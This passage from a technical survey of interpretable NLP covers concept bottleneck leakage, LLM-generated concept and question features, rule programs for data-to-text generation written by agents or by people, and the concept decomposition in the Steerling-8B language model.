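Here, $I(\hat{c};y)$ is the information the predicted concept score $\hat{c}$ gives about the label $y$, $I(c;y)$ is the information the true concept value $c$ gives about it, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label. If there are two equally common labels, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. If the true concept then gives 0.2 bits and the predicted score gives 0.5 bits, the leakage is 0.3.

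Their system, f-CBM, uses joint training with an added penalty for leakage. It also replaces each concept's single weight with a curve that people can plot, so the model has less need to hide information in the scores. They compared it with independent training and with CT-CBM, a jointly trained system, on news topics:

| AG News, smaller of two models | Accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 90.6% | – |
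| Independent training | 86.6% | 0.028 |
| CT-CBM | 91.0% | 0.244 |
| f-CBM | 90.6% | 0.005 |

f-CBM was trained to reduce the leakage score, which partly explains its result on that measure. A better test is whether correcting the concept scores improves accuracy. Moreau and colleagues replaced predicted concept scores with reference scores on a set of news articles with photographs. f-CBM was the only system whose accuracy kept improving, while CT-CBM became less accurate. The reference scores came from other models rather than from people, so this doesn't show that a human expert's corrections would help.

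Another way to recover accuracy is to add a side channel that bypasses the concepts and can supply useful information they don't cover. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists this among the remedies for leakage, because the concept scores no longer have to carry all the information the classifier needs. But a side channel weakens the supervisor's control. If it contributed −0.9 to the total for the message about the boiler, correcting the score for the baby would raise that total only to −0.2, and the label would stay routine.

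A side channel can also make a leakage score misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four types of concept model for images, and one called ECBM scored almost zero because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A buyer therefore needs to know how much the prediction depends on the concepts, as well as how much the concepts leak.

### Concept bottlenecks on large text datasets

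People would have to label thousands of texts for every concept to train a bottleneck in the original way. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) automate this in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. For classification, their CB-LLM method has five steps:

1. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, such as "Overpriced" for negative reviews.
2. A smaller model scores how similar each text is to each concept.
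3. A correction step sets negative scores to zero, along with the score of any concept that belongs to a different class from the text's correct label.
4. A language model learns to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A final layer learns to predict the label from the scores, using as few of them as it can.

They tested CB-LLM on film-review sentences (SST2), Yelp reviews, news topics (AG News) and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia), with between 208 and 476 concepts for each dataset. These are the results with RoBERTa as the underlying model:

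| Accuracy | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| CB-LLM | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| CB-LLM without the correction step | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |

CB-LLM matches the ordinary model only with the correction step, which uses the correct class labels. For example, a positive review that complains about prices gets a target of zero for "Overpriced", because that concept belongs to the negative class. The model therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", and the training targets leak the label. The version without the correction loses one to five percentage points, but it is a fairer estimate of what the named concepts can achieve.

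Sun and colleagues also paid online workers to judge the explanations. The workers rated, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's name fitted the texts that scored highest on it. CB-LLM averaged 4.12, compared with 2.75 for a rival bottleneck. When workers saw both systems' explanations for the same text, they preferred CB-LLM's half the time. The rival was a low-cost reconstruction of two earlier methods, for which a language model had labelled only 1,000 texts per dataset. A preference for one explanation over another mainly shows that the preferred one is plausible, although Sun and colleagues call these tests of faithfulness.

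A different experiment gives better evidence that the model uses its concepts. When Sun and colleagues deleted the concept "Overpriced" from the Yelp model, its classification of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate model judged that 79% of these reviews did complain about high prices. The other 564 had apparently been classified as negative because of an "Overpriced" score that their text didn't support, unless the judging model was wrong about them.

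### Yes-or-no questions as features

Another kind of concept bottleneck uses a language model to answer questions about a text and a simple classifier to predict the label from the answers. The language model isn't trained on the labels, so training can't cause its answers to encode hidden information. A yes-or-no answer can also carry less hidden information than a score with many decimal places.

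Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten features for each of three tasks. One feature for classifying news topics was whether the text contains financial or market terms. Claude Haiku then checked each text for all ten features, and logistic regression weighted the answers to predict the label. The researchers then showed Claude Haiku the classifier's mistakes and asked it to replace the features that didn't help.

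| Accuracy | News topics | Emotions in online comments | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted words | 80.0% | 31.3% | 62.3% |
| Ten yes-or-no features | 81.3% | 41.0% | 69.0% |
| Haiku labels the text directly | 89.7% | 38.7% | 50.7% |

On credit records written out as text, the direct labels were barely better than chance, because Haiku called 81% of applicants risky when only half were. But Haiku had no labelled examples in that comparison, while the ten-feature classifier learned from about 400. The test sets had only 100 items each, so the small lead on emotions may be noise. The eight-point loss on news is less likely to be noise. Ten questions apparently leave out much of what a language model can use to recognise a topic.

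Other recent work also finds that short lists can do well. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) predicted which of two replies changed someone's mind. It reached 62.1% accuracy with 16 features that a language model helped discover, compared with 63.8% for 3,205 hand-made ones. The smaller set leaves far fewer features to read and loses little accuracy, though neither set predicts persuasion well. *ACT* (2025) arranges yes-or-no questions in a decision tree, so each text needs answers only to the questions on its path. Its best versions were about five points more accurate than two methods that optimise a language model's prompt.

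Longer lists of questions are harder to read and can require more computation. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024), for example, needs a separate language model call for every question. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, study the burden on readers in tasks such as search and measuring similarity. Their most detailed set has 13,914 questions, but a set of 3,462 performs almost as well. They also replace groups of specific questions with a broader one when they explain a result, which makes the explanation shorter but less exact.

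Their system gets its answers from small models trained to imitate a language model. It performed best when a probability of about 0.3 was enough for a "yes". A reader who sees "Is it about health? Yes" may not realise that the model could have given "no" a higher probability. Oda and colleagues warn that a low threshold can make the model's standard for "yes" differ from a person's.

### Choosing between words, concepts and questions

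Selecting words works best when the label depends on a specific phrase, such as "smell gas". It is less suitable when the evidence is spread across a text or consists of something missing. If a message is routine because it mentions no danger, no phrase in it can be highlighted to show this. A rationale that is only a full stop is an obvious failure, but a sensible phrase can also mislead. If a review contains both praise and criticism, the selector may determine the overall sentiment itself and pass only the criticism to the predictor. The predictor's decision then looks simple, but the rationale doesn't show how the selector weighted the praise against the criticism.

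Named concepts are a better choice for an organisation whose staff already share a vocabulary and want to correct decisions or forbid certain reasons. They require reliable concept labels and a list of concepts that covers what matters. The clearest sign of failure is that correcting a concept's score to its true value makes the final label worse. Before launch, the housing association could have supervisors correct the scores on a few hundred messages, then check whether accuracy rises. It should test each concept separately, because a combined test could miss one leaking concept among several good ones.

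Questions make sense when there are few labelled examples and a reader can check each answer against the text. They fail if the answers are wrong, so the association would need to measure the accuracy of the answers as well as the final labels. They also fail if a question asks for the decision itself, even when the answer is right. "Does this message need an urgent visit?" might be the most accurate feature, but the language model would then be making the whole decision. Butler and colleagues guard against this by asking for concrete features that need no subjective judgement. That rule probably lowers accuracy somewhat, because "Is this story mainly about business?" would be a better guide to a news topic than whether the story mentions a merger.

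## Writing text from data with readable plans and rules

A classifier makes one decision about a text, but a system that writes a match report makes dozens, such as which events to mention, in what order and in which words. When one neural network makes all these decisions together, an editor who finds a false sentence can't tell which decision caused the error. An older approach makes the decisions one at a time and stores a readable result after each.

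This approach developed in data-to-text generation, where the input is a table, a set of database records or a stream of sensor readings.

### From three goals to one sentence

*Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2017) describes six steps that many such systems share. One of its examples is Sadio Mané's hat-trick for Southampton, the fastest in the English Premier League. The table follows the three goals through the steps, using an invented notation for the intermediate results.

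| Step | Result | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing content | goal(Mané, Southampton, 12:22), goal(Mané, Southampton, 13:46), goal(Mané, Southampton, 15:18) | Whether the system dropped anything important from a log that also lists passes and fouls |
| Ordering | Venue and attendance, then the goals by time | Whether the report will make sense in this order |
| Grouping | goals(Mané, Southampton, number 3, time span 2:56) | Which records the sentence rests on, and the arithmetic |
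| Choosing words | "scored", "three times", "in less than three minutes" | Whether the words fit the values |
| Choosing references | "Sadio Mané", because this is the first mention | Whether readers can tell who it is |
| Surface realisation | "Sadio Mané scored three times for Southampton in less than three minutes." | Grammar and punctuation |

If the finished sentence wrongly includes "in less than two minutes", an engineer can check the time span in the grouped record. If the span is 1:56, the subtraction is wrong, and if it is 2:56, the rule that turns time spans into words is wrong.

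The rules behind each step can be just as plain. One grouping rule in the survey puts two consecutive goals by the same player into one sentence. Gatt and Krahmer also note that "to score a goal" is a poor way to describe an own goal, so the rule for choosing words needs an exception. A sports editor could read and dispute both rules without knowing how to program.

Choosing how to refer to something takes more care, because the description has to single out one thing among several. Gatt and Krahmer use a scene with a small blue ball, a large green cube and a large blue ball. Size alone identifies the small ball. But the Incremental Algorithm, a well-known method, goes through the properties in a fixed order and keeps each one that rules something out. If colour comes before size, "blue" rules out the cube and "small" then rules out the other ball, so the algorithm produces "the small blue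 ball". A reader can trace the unnecessary "blue" to the order of the properties.

In *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?* (1994), Ehud Reiter observed that several generation systems had converged on similar modules in a fixed order, with no feedback from later modules to earlier ones. This order makes errors easy to trace, but it also causes some errors. If a report has to fit into 160 characters, for example, the system chooses its facts before it can measure the length of the text, so the report may be too long. Gatt and Krahmer describe designs that let the system revise earlier choices, though they are somewhat less efficient. An engineer tracing an error in such a system would also have more steps to check.

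### What templates and hand-written rules cost

In March 2014 the *Los Angeles Times* reported an earthquake near Beverly Hills within three minutes, because a program filled the gaps in a prepared text with the time, place and strength. Gatt and Krahmer give a similar template for football, "[player] scored for [team] in the [minute] minute". A person wrote every word outside the gaps, so the newspaper controls the wording completely. Filling the gaps still takes small rules, such as one that chooses the right ending for "1st" and "4th".

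In *Natural Language Generation*, van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) still consider templates and rules the most reliable way to produce standalone text, because such systems don't hallucinate. In a chapter of the same name, Reiter (2025) also finds that rules are the best way to build some applications.

These systems can still produce false statements. Many begin by interpreting raw data, which they can get wrong. *What are the Problems with Rule-Based NLG?* (Reiter, 2022) gives the example of a program that detects a slow rise in a patient's temperature and infers a possible infection. If the rise came only from an extra blanket, the program's sentence would be misleading, even though it was grammatical and fully traceable. A report can also mislead through its choice of content. It could, for example, correctly describe a player's three goals but leave out that the team lost.

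Reiter recommends writing the rules by studying human-written examples, then asking experts about unusual cases, then showing drafts to users. Each source has problems. Most of Reiter's projects had no good collection of examples to start from, and clients or colleagues often wrote fewer than ten when asked. Human writers also include things that aren't in the data, such as a player's injury.

The hardest part is making the rules work together. With 20 optional observations about a match, there are over a million possible selections ($2^{20}$), and the text has to read well for any of them. Users then ask for changes, and changing one rule may unexpectedly break another.

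It is unclear whether rules take longer to build than neural systems. Reiter (2020), in *Is building neural NLG faster than rules NLG?*, examines two comparisons. In the one on weather forecasts, the rules took 12 person-months, while Anja Belz estimated three for a machine-learning system. But the 12 person-months included research, tool-building and a dead end, and the rules had to be robust enough for daily use, which Belz's prototype did not. Reiter guesses that a comparable rule-based prototype would have taken one or two months.

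In the other comparison, Puzikov and Gurevych wrote templates in a few hours for a 2018 competition, and the templates came second in human ratings of quality. Their neural system took a few weeks, but they built it first, so they already understood the data when they started on the templates. Reiter concludes that nobody had run a fair test by 2020, and suspects that rules are no slower to build. Reiter worked on the weather rules and so has a stake in the question, but the evidence doesn't support the common claim that neural systems are much quicker to build.

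### Language models that write the rules

A language model can do much of this work by writing the rules, and the finished system then runs without it. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024) tried this in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, using the standard WebNLG benchmark. Each WebNLG example pairs a human-written text with a set of one to seven facts called triples, such as (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) and (Chopin, birth year, 1810).

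The language model wrote Python rules for particular combinations of relations. One rule might turn a birthplace and a birth year into "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland." A fixed program splits each new input into combinations for which it has a rule, applies the rules and joins the results. This system scored higher on two quality metrics than the same language model writing the text directly. It also hallucinated less than BART, a smaller neural model trained on the same examples.

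The weakness of this design is the number of combinations of relations. A subject area with 30 relations has 4,525 possible sets of up to three. For WebNLG, the method produced more than 113,000 rules. A person could understand any one of them, but nobody could read them all. The system also had no rule for a relation missing from its examples.

Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, had language models write a complete program instead. Their method uses five agents, which are language models with different roles and instructions:

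- The Test Engineer gets a list of the relations in the data, with one random triple to illustrate each. It writes sample inputs until at least three tests cover every relation.
- The Software Architect decides which functions the program needs and what each should do.
- The Software Engineer writes the functions one at a time.
- The Evaluator runs the program on the tests. A language model judges whether each output states all the facts, adds nothing and reads fluently. The run stops after five failures.
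- The Code Analyst studies the failures, then either returns particular functions to the Software Engineer or asks the Software Architect for a new design.

The cycle ends when the program passes every test or after 25 rounds (10 with GPT-4.1). Lango and Dušek ran it three times with each model and kept the program that passed the most tests. They used no human-written reference texts. The Test Engineer writes a sentence to go with each sample input, but only because this leads the model to invent more plausible inputs.

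The agents designed better programs when they chose the structure themselves than when a person fixed it in advance. In a trial with Qwen 2.5, a human-made design lowered the scores on all four quality metrics.

Each of WebNLG's 16 subject areas has its own program, averaging 168 lines, so about 2,700 lines of code replace the earlier 113,000 rules. The programs from GPT-4.1 processed the whole WebNLG test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor. BART took 249 seconds on a graphics processor, and Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, took 6,360.

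### How good the text is

Six language-processing experts from Lango and Dušek's own institution judged 100 outputs from each of three systems:

| Share of outputs with each fault | Fine-tuned BART | Prompted Llama 3.3 | Programs written by GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the data don't support | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Minor errors, such as misspelt names | 22% | 7% | 0% |
| Omitted facts | 25% | 6% | 6% |
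| Awkward or ungrammatical text | 20% | 22% | 19% |
| Repetition | 8% | 2% | 2% |

Finding no hallucinations in 100 outputs is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. When Llama 3.3 judged the entire test set, it flagged unsupported facts in 2.9% of the programs' outputs. Some of those flags may be mistakes, but Lango and Dušek warn that the programs can still produce false statements.

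The automatic scores are less one-sided. On the word-overlap measure BLEU, the GPT-4.1 programs scored 0.39, against 0.44 for BART and 0.36 for Llama. On subject areas that BART had not trained on, BART's score fell to 0.31, while the programs' score fell only to 0.36.

Lango and Dušek also used three test sets from a 2024 competition, which held real facts, facts about invented entities, and real facts with the names switched around. Llama 3.3 judged whether each output was grammatical:

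| Outputs judged grammatical | BART | Prompted Llama 3.3 | GPT-4.1 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WebNLG test | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Real facts | 69% | 98% | 73% |
| Invented entities | 62% | 94% | 74% |
| Switched names | 43% | 82% | 52% |

The programs nearly matched Llama on the standard test but fell well behind on the others, especially when the names were switched. A phrase that reads well with a country's name filled in may read badly with a person's. Some programs also crashed on the competition data because its dates were in a different format. A human programmer might have made the same mistake, and it is easy to fix once the error message appears.

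When names were switched, Llama added unsupported facts to 21% of its outputs, compared with 7% for the programs. A language model trained on text that says Chopin was born in Poland may be less likely to write that he was born in Brazil when the input gives Brazil, whereas a rule just copies the value. On the other two competition sets, the programs added unsupported facts slightly more often than Llama.

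These automatic judgements may be biased, because Llama 3.3 judged its own text as well as the programs' and had also served as the Evaluator that decided when a program was finished. The small human study is therefore more informative than the much larger automatic one.

Newer language models set a higher standard than Llama 3.3. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) had people check what Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large open model, wrote for 110 WebNLG inputs. The model contradicted none of the facts and omitted a fact only once, but nine outputs contained plausible additions that the data didn't support. These results can't be compared closely with the programs' results because the inputs and judges were different. They do suggest that the case for rule programs now depends on their adding nothing, because current models probably leave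 out less. Better models might also write better programs, as GPT-4.1 and the largest Qwen model wrote better ones than smaller models did.

### Tracing a word to its line

Lango and Dušek went further than most builders of readable systems and tested whether people could in fact follow the code. Their test is easiest to understand with a small program. In this invented one, `facts` holds what the database has about Chopin:

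```
1  clause = "was born"
2  if "birth year" in facts: clause += " in " + facts["birth year"]
3  if "birthplace" in facts: clause += " in " + facts["birthplace"]
4  text = subject
5  text += " " + clause
6  text += "."
```

The program produces "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland." Without line 3, the output would be "Chopin was born in 1810." If the database also lists Chopin's occupation, the program omits it, but a programmer can add a line to include it.

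Two professional Python programmers, one with two years' experience and one with more than ten, studied a program that the GPT-4.1 agents had written. Lango and Dušek then showed them 25 inputs with their outputs, each with one randomly chosen word highlighted, and asked which line of the program had produced that word. An answer counted as correct if deleting the line removed the word from the text. All the answers were correct, and the programmers took 9.6 seconds per answer on average.

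The programmers also received every output in which the judges had found an omission, and had to change the code so that nothing was missing. They could run the program but had no AI assistance. They fixed every omission, almost always within five minutes. They described the code as fully understandable, though it contained some unused parts.

Two people are enough to show that this can be done, and a larger group would add little to the contrast with BART. Nobody can point to the line of BART that produced a given word, and the usual way to repair such a model is to retrain it and hope that the fault disappears.

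Two programmers are too few to show how well programmers in general would do, let alone museum curators or sports editors. Even if the 25 examples were independent trials, a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of about 89%. Lango and Dušek also tested only their own method, so we don't know how much slower the programmers would have been with the 113,000 rules.

The line-finding test is also lenient. In the small program above, deleting line 5 leaves only "Chopin.", which also lacks the word "Poland", so line 5 would pass although it contains nothing about birthplaces. A stricter test would require the rest of the sentence to remain. Asking people to predict the output for a new input would be better still, since someone can find a line by searching for a word without understanding the program.

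A person checked whether the missing facts appeared after the repairs. Lango and Dušek don't report whether the repairs damaged other outputs, which is the danger Reiter describes in maintaining rules. A developer can check for this by rerunning the programs on all the old inputs, which takes a few seconds, and reading every sentence that changed.

### Language models at each step of the pipeline

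Language models can also carry out each of the classical steps separately. Osuji, Timoney and colleagues (2025) presented such a system in *Are Multi-Agents the new Pipeline Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems?* One GPT-4.1 agent orders the facts, another divides them into sentences and paragraphs, and a third writes the text. Other agents, called guardrails, check each result for faults such as missing facts or poor grammar. The system also restores the feedback that the pipelines of 1994 lacked. A supervising agent passes the guardrails' criticism back to the agent responsible, which gets up to three attempts.

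The agents brought no clear gain in quality over a single GPT-4.1 prompt with five examples. The single prompt scored 50.6 out of 100 on BLEU, and the agents scored 48.4. Three of the researchers rated 100 outputs from each system without knowing which was which. On a seven-point scale, they gave the agents 6.96 for fluency and 6.98 for leaving nothing out, compared with 6.94 and 6.97 for the single prompt. Scores this close to the maximum left almost no room to show an improvement. Osuji and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of WebNLG, and add that GPT-4.1 may have been trained on its texts. They plan to try longer and less familiar inputs.

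The agents leave a readable plan for each text, so an editor can see which step set the order of the facts. But the plan doesn't show why the agent chose that order, and it may not determine the final text. The writing agent can receive the input data and the supervisor's reasoning along with the plan, and a last agent may polish the wording. A fact could therefore reach the text without being in the plan, much as information can bypass a concept bottleneck through a side channel. One test would be to remove a fact from the plan and check whether it still appears in the text.

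### Rules in a logic language

Simonazzi and Dal Palù (2026), in *Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Rule Generation for Explainable Data-to-Text Systems*, use language models only to propose rules, which a person must approve. Their system represents a message as a tree of concepts and rewrites it in stages until it becomes a sentence. The rules are written in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the system records every rule it applies to produce each sentence.

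Three agents, a Writer, a Planner and a Developer, extend the rules. To cover expressions of time, the Writer produced examples such as "I have been studying English for five years" and "They have been living in this city since 2010". The Planner worked out that "for" goes with durations and "since" with starting points, and the Developer wrote this as Prolog code. Running the models for such a task cost about two euro cents.

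The published excerpts are short enough that a reader can find their limits. The rule for "since" requires a calendar date, so "since the merger" would need another rule. Another excerpt rewrites "A is greater than B" as "B is less than A" by swapping the two things and reversing the comparison. It reverses only "greater" and "less" and leaves other comparison words unchanged. That works for "equal", but "A is faster than B" would become "B is faster than A" unless another part of the program keeps such comparisons from reaching this rule.

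The excerpt is simplified, so the full system may handle this correctly. A reader can spot the possible mistake in one line of code and might confirm it or rule it out by reading one more. A fluent language model might make the same mistake once in a thousand sentences, and the reader would have no line of code to inspect.

Simonazzi and Dal Palù report that the new rules made the text more varied and reduced manual work. They don't say how many proposed rules people rejected or how many hours they spent on approval, so it is hard to tell how much labour the method saves. They acknowledge that some proposals were inconsistent or too general. More abstract rules were more useful but needed stricter checking, so part of the labour has moved from writing rules to reviewing them.

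### What stays hidden when a model writes the program

The Python or Prolog code that produces the text is readable, so people can see how each output was produced even though the model that wrote the code is opaque. The same is true of code written by a human programmer. People can't inspect why the model wrote one rule and not another, which matters most when the model has misunderstood the data.

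In Lango and Dušek's method, the agents must infer each relation's meaning from its name and an example. Priyanka and colleagues found language models expressing the relation "club" as "plays for", and "largest city" as "county seat". If a rule uses "plays for" in this way, the program will describe every retired footballer in the database as still playing. The tests may miss such errors because a language model judges the outputs. In Priyanka and colleagues' human-checked sample, which also included a fine-tuned model's outputs, two language models each judged outputs containing 12 unsupported additions, and together they caught only one.

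A readable program repeats this kind of error every time, but one correction removes it everywhere. Someone who knows the data should therefore read every phrase in the program before anyone uses it, which is feasible with 168 lines but not with 113,000 rules.

Comments, the notes that programmers leave in code for one another, could also mislead readers. Simonazzi and Dal Palù instruct their Developer agent to write them. Comments don't affect what the program does, so one could describe a rule correctly while the code beneath it does something else. That comment would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation, even though readers can inspect all the code.

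Updating the program is also difficult. If the database gains new relations and the developers run the agents again, they may get a program with a different structure, and the earlier inspection and repairs would no longer apply. They could instead edit the old program by hand, but then they take on the maintenance that makes large rule systems expensive.

### Beyond structured data

All these results come from a fairly easy part of the problem. Lango and Dušek's programs accept new data only if the relations mean the same as they did in training. WebNLG inputs contain at most seven facts, which somebody has already chosen. As van Miltenburg and Lin note, such tests do not require a system to interpret raw data or choose content. The agents have therefore automated the later steps of the pipeline. Combining many optional observations into a good story, the task Reiter found most painful,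 remains largely untried.

Lango and Dušek also tested their method on OpenDialKG, a collection of dialogues in which triples record the facts behind each remark. According to the automatic judge, the GPT-4.1 programs added and omitted less than BART or Llama. But they scored 0.31 on BLEU, compared with 0.94 for BART, because BART had learned the speakers' phrasing from the original dialogues. The programs also ignored earlier remarks in the conversation, which a real reply must take into account.

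Ordinary text doesn't come as triples, so a system that summarises a tenant's letter would first have to extract the facts, and it could mistranslate them, as semantic parsers can. It could show those facts to a clerk to check before a rule program wrote the summary. The summary would still omit anything the extraction missed, including things that fit no relation in the database, such as how worried the tenant sounds.

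A housing association could sensibly use a rule-based program to confirm repair appointments, since the flat, the date and the engineer's name are already in its bookings table, and a wrong date would waste the tenant's and engineer's time. It would need a general language model to answer complaints, because it could not write rules for every complaint a tenant might send.

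## Building interpretability into a general language model

A general language model can reply to a complaint about anything, but it normally has no plan, rule or concept score for a person to check. Several research groups have tried to add a readable part to the model during training. Steerling-8B, a 2026 model from Guide Labs, does this at an unusually large scale.

### Five design principles

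Gao and colleagues sort such designs by the principle that is meant to make them readable:

| Principle | What the designers do | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Use operations with a clear mathematical meaning | B-cos layers | Less flexible, slower to train |
| Concept alignment | Tie internal values to concepts people can name | Concept bottlenecks | May need labels and lose other information |
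| Representational decomposability | Split the representation into parts that people can change separately | Backpack models | Separation is hard to enforce |
| Explicit modularisation | Send each input through a few of many modules | Mixture-of-experts models | Choosing modules complicates training |
| Latent sparsity induction | Train a standard network to use few connections or activations | Weight-sparse transformers | Harder to train, possibly less capable |

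These principles overlap, and most of them give a model structure without guaranteeing that its parts have a meaning people can understand. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, an engineer can see that a question about Dallas went to module 12. But developers usually train these models to spread work evenly across the modules, so module 12 may also handle questions about tax law and recipes. Gao and colleagues also note that researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale.

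### How Steerling-8B splits a score

Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It mainly follows the principle of concept alignment. Like other transformers, it turns the text at each position into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and a final layer uses $h$ to score every token it might output. Madsen and colleagues insert a concept layer just before that final layer, which splits the hidden state into three parts:

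$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the sum of 33,732 named concepts, each multiplied by how active it is. In the same way, $\hat{u}$ sums 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model finds for itself during training. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the final layer only multiplies and adds, the score of a token $y$ splits the same way:

$$\text{score}(y) = \hat{k}^{T}W_y + \hat{u}^{T}W_y + \varepsilon^{T}W_y$$

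where $W_y$ is the final layer's list of weights for that token. Suppose the model has to complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". With invented numbers, the score for "Austin" might be:

| Part | Activity | Effect on "Austin" at full activity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named: Texas geography | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Named: state government | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Unnamed concept A | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
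| Unnamed concept B | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Residual | | | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | | **6.0** |

Deleting only "Texas geography" lowers the score by exactly 1.8, to 4.2. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one score.

This exactness doesn't show that the concepts are good, because the residual is whatever they leave out. The three parts would add up to the original hidden state however bad the concepts were. Researchers could split an ordinary model's hidden state just as exactly by adding a leftover term. The layer also blocks no information, unlike a strict concept bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that if the residual carried most of the information, the split would be exact but explain almost nothing. They rely on training to prevent that.

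### Five conditions for an explanation

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions:

- Nativeness: the values in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the score.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it. If $\Delta$ is the actual change in the score and $\hat{\Delta}$ the predicted one, then $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$ for a chosen tolerance $\xi$. For "Texas geography", both are −1.8, so the error is zero.
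- Validity: the change puts the model in a state that its training covered.
- Interpretation: a concept's name accurately describes what its value encodes. A "sports" value that also carries information about gender fails this condition through concept leakage, even if the arithmetic is right.
- Coverage: the explained parts account for at least a chosen fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the model reports the rest as unexplained.

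The validity condition is one reason Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It is trained to fill in words that have been replaced by a mask token, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens by filling in the masks within each block. Masking "Dallas" to measure how much the word mattered therefore gives the model the kind of input it was trained on. An ordinary next-token model has usually not been trained on masked words, so the change in its output when a word is masked may reveal little about how much that word mattered.

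Madsen and colleagues say that their definition covers particular questions about an output and doesn't make every neuron or attention head understandable. The concept layer comes after 32 transformer layers, so it could show that "Texas geography" raised the score of "Austin", but not how the earlier layers computed that Dallas is in Texas.

Some of Steerling-8B's functions also don't fully meet the conditions. To steer the model towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues add the concept's direction to the hidden state in earlier layers. The later layers transform the result in ways that can't be predicted from the sum alone. To score input words, they gradually change each word's numbers from the mask's to the word's own and add up the effects. The model was trained on masks and words, but not on the blends between them, so validity is certain only at the two ends.

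### Making and checking the concept library

Madsen and colleagues found no existing concept list broad enough for general text, so they built one in five steps:

1. They cut 6.6 million documents, including web pages, papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million short chunks.
2. Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model, tagged each chunk with its topic, purpose, tone and details. This produced about 14 million different tags.
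3. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning, putting "missing pet" with "missing dog". The researchers discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups.
4. Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group, and the researchers merged near-duplicates.
5. They trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and used it to label the training text, about 11 billion chunks.

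The labels from the last step are noisy. Mistral rated their relevance to held-out chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means weakly present and 3 means moderately present. They averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for concepts taken directly from Mistral's own tags. Mistral had helped write the library it was rating, but people who rated small samples from the earlier steps scored them about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did.

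Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in chunks with that label. Nine people saw only these lists, suggested names and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. The concept was recognisable in 55% of responses and borderline in 27%, and the words seemed incoherent in 17%.

Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

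| Source of the name | Average fit, 1–5 |
|---|---|
| The library | 3.98 |
| Another person in the study | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept nearby in a subject classification | 2.08 |

A library name had a 62% chance of outscoring a human one, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 66%. This is good evidence that Mistral can name a list of words, though the test covered only 34 concepts, or 0.1% of the library.

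But these people judged the library, not the trained model. A concept can be well named even if the value Steerling-8B computes for it means something else. To check the model, Madsen and colleagues took a sample of concepts, found the tokens each one promotes most, and had Mistral rate how well those tokens matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means the tokens partially represent the concept and 4 means they mostly do. To correct a concept's score, a supervisor would need to know which concepts fall well below that average.

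### What the training rewards

Training minimises the sum of four losses:

$$L = L_{\text{language}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{independence}}$$

In the main training run, all three weights $\lambda$ were 1. The language loss penalises wrong guesses about the masked tokens.

The concept loss penalises wrong guesses about which named concepts are present. Its labels apply to whole chunks, so the model first combines its scores $k_{c,t}$ for concept $c$ at each masked token $t$ into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

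$$p_c = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

If "Texas geography" scores 0.5 at each of three masked tokens, $p_c$ is $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$. The penalty is $-\ln 0.875$, or about 0.13, if the chunk has that label, and $-\ln 0.125$, or about 2.08, if it doesn't.

The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the correct named concepts leave out:

$$L_{\text{reconstruction}} = \lVert \hat{u} - (h - \hat{k}^{*}) \rVert^2$$

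Here $\hat{k}^{*}$ is the named part computed from the labels, and training averages the loss over the masked tokens. The more the unnamed concepts capture, the less is left for the residual. The independence loss penalises covariance between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ to discourage the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones.

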